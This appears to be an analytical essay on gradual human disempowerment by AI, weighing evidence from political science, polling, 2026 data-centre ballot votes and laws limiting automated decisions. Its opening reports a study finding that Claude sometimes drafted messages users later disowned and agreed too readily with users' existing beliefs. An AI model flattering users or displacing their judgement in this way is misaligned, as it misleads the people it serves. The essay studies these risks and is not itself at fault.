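Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. But they did so less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and said things like "it wasn't me". Anthropic says people gave up their judgement voluntarily, rather than Claude overriding it, and usually accepted Claude's answers with little resistance.

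The study only partly supports the conclusion that people consent at first and regret it later. It compared two sets of conversations rather than following the same users over time, and the researchers often identified the second set by looking for expressions of regret, so its low ratings partly reflect how they chose it. Still, approval at the time is poor evidence that people would approve once they knew the results.

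People who had come to believe something false and seemed to have acted on it were an exception, and kept rating their conversations highly. Someone who sends a cruel message may regret it after seeing the reply, but someone who has accepted a false picture of the world has nothing to compare it with. Losing political influence seems more like having a false picture of the world, since voters never see what the country would have been like if people had kept making the decisions.

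None of this measures political influence directly. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, and they deliberately left out of their definition whether the world goes the way a person wants. Someone with accurate beliefs and firm values would count as fully empowered even in a country whose elections changed nothing, while someone who lets Claude write all their love letters can still vote. The researchers suggest one connection, that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

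### Why small steps are hard to resist

Political scientists have studied a closer parallel, in which elected leaders dismantle a democracy gradually. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) distinguishes this from a sudden collapse such as a coup, and counts 37 cases in 25 countries in which the quality of democracy fell without the system collapsing. In the process it describes, elections, freedom of speech and association, and the rule of law all decay through many small changes, each of which may be harmless or even defensible by itself.

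Poland's treatment of its constitutional court in 2015 is a good example. The new governing party passed rules requiring the court to have thirteen of its fifteen judges present, decide by a two-thirds majority, and hear cases in the order they arrived. A reasonable person might support any of these rules. But the party had disputed several appointments, leaving fewer than thirteen judges with undisputed seats. Under the new rules, the court could not validly decide anything, including whether the rules were lawful. The court struck them down anyway, and the government ignored the ruling.

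Citizens who want to resist also have to coordinate, since few people will march or change their vote over a principle unless they expect many others to do the same. Following the political scientist Barry Weingast, Clayton (2022) explains in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* that citizens have to agree on which principles matter and on when someone has violated them. This is easier when tanks surround the parliament, because everyone sees them and knows that everyone else has too, than when a rule changes the order in which a court hears its cases. Huq and Ginsburg therefore expect American leaders who want to weaken democracy to avoid formal constitutional amendments, which would attract attention and give opponents something to rally around.

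Clayton tested whether people recognise the early steps. In August 2022, she had 2,914 American adults read about a change that one party had made in a state legislature. One group read about a change that did not threaten democracy. A second read that the legislature had given itself the power to accept or reject election results. A third read about the same power and then learned that the party had lost an election, claimed fraud with very little evidence, and used the power to reject the result. She then asked all three groups whether the scenario threatened democracy and whether they supported what the party did.

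| What people read about | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported the party's action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| New power over results | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| New power, then used | 75.1% | about a third |

These results support both sides. Most people saw the early step as a threat. If we subtract the 43.8% who saw a threat even in a harmless change, the early step raised about two thirds as much extra alarm as the full seizure of power. But nearly half supported the early step, and support was far higher when their own party was responsible. Also, if over four in ten people see a threat in a harmless change, a politician can easily dismiss a real warning as one more complaint.

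Recognition may not be enough in any case. Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski built a model in which voters can see what is happening and still lose control. Grillo and colleagues set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Voters, the leader and a challenger each have a preferred policy, which is a point on a line. The voters' point is 0 and the leader's is somewhere between 0 and 1. Voters lose the square of the distance between their own point and the policy they get. If the leader is at 0.3, they lose 0.09.

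2. A new challenger appears in each period. With some probability, the challenger agrees with the voters exactly and would cost them nothing. Otherwise the challenger is an extremist at −1, who would cost them 1.

3. The leader decides whether to tilt the system in his favour. Each time he does so, he raises the chance that he will stay in office even if voters reject him. That chance starts at zero and never falls.

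4. Voters decide whether to keep supporting him. If the challenger is an extremist, they face a trade-off. Keeping the leader costs them only 0.09 now, but makes it harder to remove him when a better challenger comes along.

Suppose voters accept the trade three times, and the leader's chance of surviving a rejection rises to 20%, then 50%, then 80%. If a challenger who agrees with them completely then appears, they have only a one in five chance of removing the leader. Voters accept the trade when the leader is popular or good challengers are rare, because they see little value in being able to replace him. A very unpopular leader also tilts the system in his favor, because he has no other hope of staying in office. Voters can deter a leader from doing this only between these extremes.

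The case of the popular leader is the worrying one because AI could follow the same pattern. If AI runs the tax office much better than any human alternative, voters may notice each step that makes it harder to go back and still accept it, just as they accept a good leader who is slowly becoming impossible to remove. In the model, the better the current arrangement is, the less people value the ability to replace it, so better AI would probably make this worse.

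Voters can also make mistakes because they don't know a leader's intentions. In a different model that Grillo and colleagues review, voters cannot tell a leader who only wants a bold policy from one who wants power for its own sake. They may approve a reform that both would propose, then regret it when they learn which one they elected. This model fits delegation less well, because a ministry that buys software usually wants what it says it wants.

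More broadly, the parallel with backsliding is limited because gradual disempowerment is supposed to be a spontaneous process that nobody is driving. Grillo and colleagues prefer the word "backsliding" to "erosion" because "erosion" suggests such a process. Voters would find it harder to organise without a would-be autocrat to identify and vote out. But nobody would be planning the steps to escape notice, and many officials might be glad to reverse them. I expect the difficulty of organising to matter more at the start and these advantages to matter more once people are alarmed, though neither effect has been measured.

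Sceptics can also reply that most rich democracies have survived. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, concludes from cases of breakdown and survival between 1920 and 2019 that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure. But this conclusion applies to countries whose wealth comes from industry rather than from rents such as oil revenue. If AI makes rich countries more like oil states, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, their record of survival may not continue.

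### Would AI advisers warn people?

Citizens of past democracies had no capable AI systems to advise them. An honest AI adviser could compare ten years of public records and tell voters which decisions people no longer make. It might also help voters coordinate, because if millions of people asked the same question and got the same answer, each would have some reason to think others knew too.

A warning from chatbots would reach only the people who ask them about politics. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports that only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the elections. Labow puts the share who had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot at 21%, and the share using it to decide whom to vote for at 10%. Far more people use chatbots for other things, so the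 habit of asking them about elections could spread quickly, but at present most voters would not hear the warning.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that leaders and the public often prefer bad advice. The Claude study gives this some support. When a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually because Claude had agreed too readily with what the person already thought, and users tended to like such conversations. An AI trained only to win approval would probably tell people that their country was well governed.

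Companies do not have to train it that way. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, and had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each. They then picked the answers that scored best on a preference model, a system developers use in training to judge answers. This one rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing by its scores barely changed how common disempowering answers were. So this kind of training does not push AI strongly towards flattery, but it does not remove the problem either. Anthropic says that flattery has declined with each generation of its models.

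How much people want the truth probably depends on how much a mistake would hurt them. Someone who asks about a lump in their neck needs an accurate answer, and will soon abandon an adviser that gets such things wrong. Someone who asks whether voters still control the government loses almost nothing by accepting a comforting but false answer, because one vote rarely changes a result. Davidson expects AI to be truthful wherever people can check it, but they can hardly check the answer to that question. A minister who has just automated the tax office has a stronger reason to avoid bad news, since the truth might get them fired.

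An honest warning helps only if people believe it. In another of the models that Grillo and colleagues review, an opposition politician sees signs that the leader is subverting democracy and can call on the public to resist. But the politician would take office if the leader fell, which is a reason to raise false alarms. That incentive grows as the public becomes readier to respond. An AI adviser might be more credible than the opposition because it has no office to win. But the company that built it has interests, and voters may wonder whether a firm that sells software to the government would let its product advise them to take back the work that software does.

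## Second check: would discontent become organised pressure?

Dislike of AI puts pressure on a government only when many people act on it together. That usually takes a clear grievance, someone to blame, enough concern to change votes, an organisation that can keep up the effort, and a party that expects to gain from taking up the issue. A group can sometimes do without one or two of these. The American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 needed no party because they had a union, a specific fear about their work and a known set of studios to negotiate with. Someone who gets a software-drafted reply to a planning application has none of these things.

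### A weak grievance and nobody obvious to blame

Suppose a town's schools adopt an AI tutor. Test scores rise, and over several years the school board lets the tutor's maker decide more and more of what children learn. The parents who might object rely on the tutor every evening for homework help. The board chose the product, head teachers renewed the contract, parents signed up and the company issued updates, so nobody in particular took the curriculum out of local hands. Campaigners would have to ask parents to oppose something they like, and could not point to one decision to reverse.

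Using AI may make people less willing to restrict it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) gave some respondents help from generative AI, who then saw more benefit in it for themselves and for society and became less supportive of limits on its use. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy. If this holds more widely, the spread of AI could strengthen demand for public payments while weakening demand for restrictions, which is close to Hadshar's fear that voters will campaign for income and forget political safeguards. A single experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts.

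Campaigners can still blame the few very rich people who own or run the leading AI companies, and some of the public's anger at elites is already turning towards them. But a campaign against billionaires would probably demand a tax on them, and the school board could collect its share of that tax without taking back any decisions from AI.

### Whom workers blamed for earlier automation

Research on earlier waves of automation, most of it about robots and ordinary software, gives sceptics little reason to expect that people will blame the right cause. In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she told people that automation threatened more jobs than trade or immigration did. They still opposed trade and immigration, as Axios reported in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). They also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new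 technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

Politicians have reasons not to correct this misdirected blame. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that populists neglect automation because their voters agree about restricting imports but feel conflicted about restricting machines. For example, a tariff on foreign steel seems to hurt foreigners, while a limit on robots hurts the local factory that wanted to buy them.

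The people at risk may not know it, either. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues cite several studies that found little or no correlation between how exposed workers are to automation and how exposed they feel.

Studies disagree about what workers want from government when they worry about technology. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues found little overall support for slowing the adoption of new technology at work. Those who worried about technology did want governments to slow it, but showed little extra demand for compensation. Yet in an experiment described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than retrain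 or change occupation.

One reason for such mixed results may be that the same information pushes people in different directions. In the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people scientific findings about automation and jobs. This reduced their concern on average, but its effect on the policies they wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some moved in opposite directions. If half of a sample becomes ten points more supportive of a policy and the other half ten points less, the average does not change. An experiment that finds no average effect could therefore miss many people changing their views. But a campaign needs people to move the same way, so this possibility gives little support to sceptics who expect a backlash to prevent disempowerment.

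### AI has moved votes without becoming an issue

Earlier shocks from robots and imports tended to help right-wing parties, but the effect of AI in its first years seems to have been different. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared 2,715 American counties across the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. For each occupation in a county, they measured how much the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills had changed. They then weighted these changes by how many of the county's workers were in each occupation around 2009, long before ChatGPT.

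An increase of about one AI vacancy in every thousand, or one standard deviation, raised the Democratic share of the vote by 3.4 percentage points. The researchers think this happened for two reasons. In strongly Republican counties, where the effect was about 5 points, moderate voters seem to have rewarded the Democratic president for a better local economy. In Democratic strongholds, where it was about 2 points, the new jobs attracted graduates, who lean Democratic.

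These effects are surprisingly large for such a small change in hiring. The researchers controlled for factors including trade, robots and the pandemic, and did not find the same pattern between 2016 and 2020. But places that attract AI jobs may have moved towards the Democrats for unmeasured reasons. The study also tracks demand for people with AI skills, so it cannot show how people vote where AI has replaced workers.

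If the result is right, AI changed votes because voters credited the president for their local economy, whether or not they had an opinion about AI. Voters could also blame the government if AI destroyed jobs, but that would be a poor way to control delegation. They would remove whoever was in office, and the next government might be just as keen on AI.

Research on AI has so far mostly repeated the older findings about blame. Antoniades and colleagues reviewed this research and found no systematic evidence of a revolt against the technology, while workers still blame trade and immigration for their insecurity. The new work does overturn the assumption that automation must help the political right, at least while AI is creating jobs in the places that adopt it.

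### Anger or resignation

People who expect AI to take their job may not be the most likely to join a backlash. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported it. About 37% of those in work thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. The more strongly people expected this, the less pessimistic they were about AI's effect on their country's politics. Their expectations had no significant relation to whether they would vote for a right-wing or populist party.

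The explanation may be that many people who expect to lose their present job expect to find another. Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. Among those who expected AI to replace them, roughly half of the workers who most valued purpose, community or status thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who cared mainly about pay.

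Jacobs found the reverse among people who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry. They were much more pessimistic about AI's political effects, and in Britain they were also more likely to say that the system is rigged. Part of this may be because pessimistic people answer similar questions pessimistically, and the survey cannot establish cause and effect. Still, the results suggest that pressure is more likely to form when a whole trade feels threatened than when many individuals each expect to be replaced. Members of a threatened trade are also easier to organise because they often share a union, an employer or at least a professional association.

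People who see no way of winning may give up instead of protesting. The nearest evidence comes from Jacobs, who asked people how much guaranteed income they would need before they quit their jobs. The offers started at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps to 120%. About three quarters would leave for 100%, while a fifth refused even the highest offer. People who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less, by two to four percentage points for each standard deviation in perceived likelihood. Perhaps they expected to lose the job anyway and wanted to get something for it. Citizens who reasoned the same way about politics might accept a modest payment instead of a say in how AI is used.

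This is weak evidence of resignation. The difference is small, and people who were confident of finding an equally good job elsewhere also asked for less, so asking for less can be a sign of confidence. Quitting a job is very different from giving up on politics.

Some of Jacobs's evidence favours the sceptics. About three quarters of the workers he classified cared most about something other than pay, and a government cannot replace that with a monthly transfer. He notes that welfare payments did little to reduce the populist reaction to earlier automation. Hadshar worried that people would take money and stop resisting, but many who took it might still feel they had lost something important. They could vote for change or withdraw from public life, and nobody yet knows which is more likely.

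### Few parties want to slow AI down

Voters cannot elect a party that would restrict AI unless one offers to. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used keyword lists in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might be about AI, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. On a test set of 538 speeches, the model's judgements of relevance matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time. The model then recorded whether each relevant speech presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted to do about it.

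The subject is growing from a very low base. Speeches that might be about AI rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two, speeches on AI and work went from about 0.2% of parliamentary debate to about 0.6%. Most of what politicians proposed in them would speed up the use of AI or help people adapt to it:

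| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enable and invest | Support for firms, infrastructure, public AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict | Worker voice, limits on surveillance, moratoria | 21.8% |
| Train | Reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensate | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties presented AI as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of the speeches that took a clear view. So did the radical right, even though workers at risk from automation have often supported such parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that radical-right politicians find it more natural to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries. Only the radical left both consistently presented AI as a threat, in about nine out of ten speeches, and preferred to restrict it. Greens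 were evenly divided between restriction and investment, and social democrats leaned towards investment.

Parties in government were also somewhat keener on AI than parties in opposition, after allowing for ideology. The difference may only reflect which parties happened to be in office. But a party that campaigned to limit AI could well soften its position once it had to run hospitals and balance a budget.

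These speeches give sceptics some support. Restriction came up in them more than nine times as often as compensation, and before most of the feared job losses. Earlier research had led political scientists to expect that parties would wait for technology to destroy jobs and then argue about how to compensate people. Chueri and Törnberg also cite surveys in which people support slowing or regulating technology, and they raise the possibility that parties have not kept up with public unease, in which case a politician could win votes by responding to it.

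However, much of the talk of restriction concerned copyright and the protection of artists and the media (36.1%) or safeguards against job loss (27.2%), rather than who makes decisions. Only 13.0% of it, or about 3% of all the responses in the table, concerned the management of workers by algorithm, protections for platform workers and human oversight. Chueri and Törnberg excluded speeches about AI that had nothing to do with work, so parliaments may have said more about human control in debates on policing or the courts.

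Voters may demand little action partly because of what politicians choose to discuss. *Technological risk and policy preferences*, the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of the study by Gallego and colleagues, reports their speculation that few people call for redistribution because few public figures connect it with automation. The same could be true of limits on delegation. Low demand today is therefore weak evidence about the next decade, since one successful campaign could lead voters to make the connection.

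### Who has influence while voters look elsewhere

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Free Systems, May 2026), the political scientist Andy Hall argues that Americans are anxious about AI but have not begun a real backlash, by which he means concrete demands for punitive policies. In a survey that January, AI was gaining importance among voters faster than any other issue but was not yet in their top twenty. When Fox News asked people in an April poll to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% named AI.

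Hall guesses that the backlash will start when unemployment rises by two percentage points and people have a clear story that blames AI. In recent American elections, the president's party has lost about one point for each extra point of unemployment, so a rise of two points could decide a close race. The effect would also reach beyond people who lost their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by how their friends and neighbours are doing.

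Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates behind it come mostly from times when unemployment rose as the economy weakened, whereas AI could put people out of work during a boom. A bigger problem for sceptics is that a lot of delegation to AI would not raise unemployment. A ministry can let software make its decisions and still keep all its staff, which would bring unemployment no closer to Hall's threshold.

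Low salience also affects whom legislators listen to. Suppose a rule requiring human review of automated decisions would cost a company $200 million a year and would be worth $5 a year to each of 100 million citizens. The rule is worth $500 million a year in total, far more than it costs. But the company will pay for lobbyists and lawyers, while hardly any citizen will write a letter over $5. A legislator who sides with the company loses few votes, unless someone makes the public care.

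The AI industry has the motive and the opportunity to use this advantage. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) describes how American industry is concentrating more of its capital in AI because of the need for computing power. It argues that this gives technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, or gaining control over their regulators. It also describes public opinion as unsettled. Many people fear for their jobs, but a majority seems optimistic about AI overall, and answers vary with age and the wording of the question. Opinion may be unsettled because forecasts differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable. The companies know what a rule would cost them, but many workers cannot tell whether they need its protection.

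Companies also hold much of the evidence that campaigners would need. In *AIPolitics 15*, a reply to Hall, Saunders agrees that no revolt over jobs has arrived, though he thinks a cultural backlash has. He notes that Anthropic publishes data on how people use its models, but that OpenAI, according to the *New York Times*, has held back internal research on subjects such as long-run economic forecasts and how ChatGPT steers people's careers. Government agencies test AI models too, but no group representing displaced workers is listed among those who see the results. Without better information, campaigners may struggle to establish the clear story that Hall thinks a backlash needs.

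Some companies have started making offers before the public has demanded anything. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Hall doubts that this will prevent a backlash, because the powerful have usually agreed to such bargains only under pressure, as when strikes and mass movements pushed Franklin Roosevelt towards the New Deal. But the offers could influence what people bargain about. All three concern money or leisure, and winning them would give the public no more say over what AI systems decide.

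### Could a narrower complaint grow into a broader one?

Sceptics can reply that movements often begin with a proxy grievance, a smaller, more concrete complaint that stands in for a larger one. People can start by protesting against a data centre, a stolen song or a chatbot that harmed a child, rather than against "loss of influence", and later discover that they have opponents in common. Something like this happened during the Industrial Revolution, when hardship in Britain's industrial towns fed Chartism, a mass movement of the 1830s and 1840s. Many people angry about wages and poor relief came to support its demand for the vote for all men.

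For this to happen with AI, people would have to want more after winning their first demand. Many current complaints seem unlikely to lead to further demands. A songwriter who wins royalties whenever a company trains AI on her work will earn more as AI spreads. Residents who object to a data centre may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere. Hall cites the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who thinks much of this opposition is ordinary resistance to building nearby.

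Complaints about automated decisions at work are a better starting point, because the remedy itself limits delegation. A union that wins human review of dismissals can naturally go on to demand human review of hiring or promotion. Hall describes the many bills on such matters in American state legislatures as modest, but they come much closer to addressing what worries Kulveit and colleagues than a large public payment would.

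Somebody would also have to bring the complaints together. Songwriters, parents and warehouse staff have different opponents and could each settle separately. A federation of unions or a political party could persuade them that they share a cause. Evidence that fear of automation makes workers keener to join unions suggests that unions might grow. The radical left is currently the only party family that consistently argues for restriction in parliament, and it rarely governs alone. The radical right could bring in many more voters if it came to support restriction.

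The widening would also have to happen fairly fast. Hall notes that the political adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century. The Chartists failed, but factories still needed workers, so later movements could try again with strikes and the threat of disorder. People whose work AI had made unnecessary might not get as many attempts.

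## Third check: would pressure produce rules that hold?

Voters in the United States showed in November 2026 that opposition to AI can win elections. Many of them were voting on data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. These results are the best evidence so far on whether public pressure turns into law, but laws against data centres may do little to limit what people hand over to AI systems.

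### The local votes

On 3 November, local voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports for the election-tracking site Ballotpedia that the side opposing data centres won 40 of them. Voters defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed development and passed 27 against it:

| Type of measure passed | Number |
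|---|---|
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 |
| Full ban | 5 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Zoning rules | 2 |
| Requirement that voters approve certain projects | 2 |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 |

The 17 bans are hard to reconcile with the Washington Post's argument, reported in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), that voters had not rejected data centres and were only demanding better terms. But the 40 victories are less impressive than they sound, because nine were non-binding, including seven statements of support that voters rejected. Opponents also tend to force such votes where they are already strong, though this can't explain the whole result, because national polls find similar opposition. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*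 (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, including 52% of Republicans.

The only exception in November was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, which voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large developments. The measure would not have affected the big data centre already planned there (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

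Voters had also backed limits in all six local votes earlier in the year, bringing the total to 46 out of 47 by mid-November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). But on 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, in referendums on two bond issues that residents had petitioned for (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That makes the total 46 out of 49, with two more towns due to vote later in December. Construction in Clarksville had already begun, and the vote did not decide whether it would continue. People may well be more willing to stop a planned project than one already being built.

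Some of these rules should last. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, passed a ban that future city councils cannot overturn, and a campaigner told Governing that developers would gain nothing by funding friendly candidates. But the developer there had withdrawn in March, so no opponent with money at stake has tested the ban yet. Courts could also strike down such rules. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) mentions a judge who let a referendum go ahead but warned that its result might be invalid.

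### What happened in Texas

State governments can do far more than towns, and Texas matters most. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data-centre capacity due in 2028. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship there after promising to pause new approvals until the legislature passed protections for residents.

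Hinojosa's opponent, the Republican governor Greg Abbott, moved towards her position during the campaign. He had signed a generous tax break for data centres in 2015 and was still praising the industry in late 2025. As rural opposition grew, he ordered an audit of data centres in August 2026, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing them permits. Hinojosa called the halt a scam and predicted that he would lift it right after the election.

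She was wrong by nine days. Abbott's office told the regulator on 13 November that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and permitting had resumed by 16 November (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The grid operator did not plan to publish its findings until 10 December. One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant to supply a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

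The pause lasted less than eight weeks. Abbott imposed it when he needed votes and lifted it when he no longer did, roughly as one would expect when a rule depends on one official's incentives. Hinojosa seems right that only legislation would protect Texans.

Some construction permits also got through during the pause. In October, two campaign groups found that the regulator's automated filing system had cleared them despite the governor's order. The regulator suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper so that staff could review each case. In this small example, a government took decisions back from a machine, and it went well because the agency still had staff who could judge an application. It also shows that a leader's order can fail to change what an agency's software does, and that outsiders may be the ones who notice.

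Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027, 67 days after Abbott lifted his pause. She can replace his directives immediately and choose who chairs the relevant agencies, but new commissioners need confirmation from the state Senate, which Republicans kept in November. Democrats won the Texas House. Laws passed in the spring would generally take effect only in September. Some kind of law is likely, since 23 of the 31 senators already support repealing the tax break.

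But her demands are those of a tough negotiator. She wants developers to use union labour, give up secrecy agreements, prove that households will not pay more for power or water, and let communities influence where they build. Since the election she has told CNN that she doesn't hate data centres, only the way they take advantage of Texas. Curi says that most political analysts expect no permanent block, and that most of the American data centres due in 2027 are already under construction. Nearly two thirds of the capacity due in 2028 could face delays. For now, the likely result in Texas is a delay followed by a partial limit on construction.

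### How much the result had to do with AI

The polls appear to contradict each other. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI drove only 1% of votes and came last on his list (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both can be true because a voter can call five issues major factors but name only one as the deciding factor, and for most people that was the cost of living. Data centres mattered partly because they seemed to raise the cost of living through electricity bills. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. Politicians can therefore expect to gain from restricting AI even though few people would switch parties over it. This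 pressure is weaker than the 40 victories suggest, and it may fade if electricity bills fall.

The defeat of pro-AI politicians is also weaker evidence than it looks. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their AI policies and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "boosters". But Republicans were generally much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, and they had a terrible year. Showing that AI made the difference would require comparing boosters with sceptics from the same party in similar districts.

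When the August survey asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life, such as noise. Running a data centre silently on its own solar panels would address most of these concerns, but the AI systems inside it could take over just as many decisions.

There are hints of a broader concern. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the discussion Mills reports on that voters felt the world was speeding up and was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one specific thing AI was doing. Some of Buchanan's focus groups worried about surveillance and called data centres soulless buildings where nobody works. Sceptics of gradual disempowerment can fairly cite this as evidence that people sense a loss of influence even if they can't name it. However,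 it comes from two political professionals' impressions, and none of the measures in the table gives anybody more control over what an AI system decides.

### What a limit on buildings can do

Restricting data centres could still slow delegation indirectly, by making computing power scarce and expensive. The effect would depend on how much of the cost of using AI comes from computing. For example, a benefits agency might pay a clerk $40 to decide a claim that software could decide with 50 cents' worth of computing. If a shortage quadrupled the price of computing, the software would cost $2 and the agency would still save 95%. The shortage would matter much more to a company that needed vast amounts of computing to train its next model or run thousands of AI researchers.

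So limits on data centres would do little to stop an office from using AI that already exists, but they might delay more capable AI. This would give institutions more time, which Hadshar and Davidson agree reduces the danger. The delay would be useful if legislators spent it writing rules for delegation rather than assuming they had already dealt with AI.

Developers can also build elsewhere. After Hinojosa's win, an industry group said its members would keep building, and President Trump said he would work with states that wanted the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). If Texas held back half of its planned capacity for 2028 and developers moved three quarters of that half to other places, new capacity would fall by only about 5% nationally. In practice they could not move so much so quickly, because other states also lack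 grid connections, and three of the states with the most planned capacity after Texas also elected Democrats. A Texas agency could still rent computing from a data centre in Oklahoma or Norway, and nobody who dealt with the agency would notice the difference.

### Laws that limit delegation itself

A few laws do restrict which decisions people may hand over. The broadest restriction, in the European Union's data protection regulation, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, a bank cannot normally let software refuse a loan with no human involved. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents.

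The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an organisation can escape it by adding a person to the process. The EU's highest court partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. But it is still hard to tell whether a human reviewer is really deciding. An official who signs 300 decisions in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. To know whether the official was judging the cases, a regulator would have to check how long the official spent on them and how often the official overruled the software.

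American rules are narrower, and the strongest tend to concern health. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Illinois went further in August 2025 and barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, although therapists may use it for paperwork. The laws passed with little trouble. They also match Pew's polling. Of the healthcare tasks Pew asked about, respondents least wanted AI to decide insurance claims.

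Rules about work have fared worse. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have some automated hiring tools audited for bias and to tell applicants about them. The law doesn't limit how much employers can delegate to these tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers could decide whether the law covered their software, so a missing audit did not prove a breach. California's legislature came closer to setting a limit in 2025, when it passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

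Courts have allowed delegation in some cases and reversed it in others. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined people's records to flag possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it did too little to protect privacy. Civil-liberties groups and a trade union federation had brought the case.

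The clearest reversal comes from Australia, where from 2016 the government used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to estimate people's incomes and demand that they repay welfare. The estimates were often wrong. After years of complaints and two legal challenges, ministers abandoned the method in 2019, and in May 2020 they promised to refund A$721 million. This supports the sceptics, because people with little money or power got a government to stop leaving a decision to a machine. But Robodebt was cruel, inaccurate and unlawful, and if it had calculated every debt correctly, its opponents would have had no victims whose cases they could take to court.

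Comprehensive laws have been harder to keep on schedule. Colorado passed one in 2024 that covered AI in hiring, housing, lending and other important decisions, then postponed it before it took effect. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in areas such as employment, public benefits and the courts. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. A delay of a year or two need not defeat such rules, but it does suggest that they are most vulnerable between the vote and enforcement, when companies know what compliance will cost and nobody has benefited yet.

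### Money and the national fight

The AI industry spent heavily to shape the next Congress. Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. Public First, a rival network, favours regulation.

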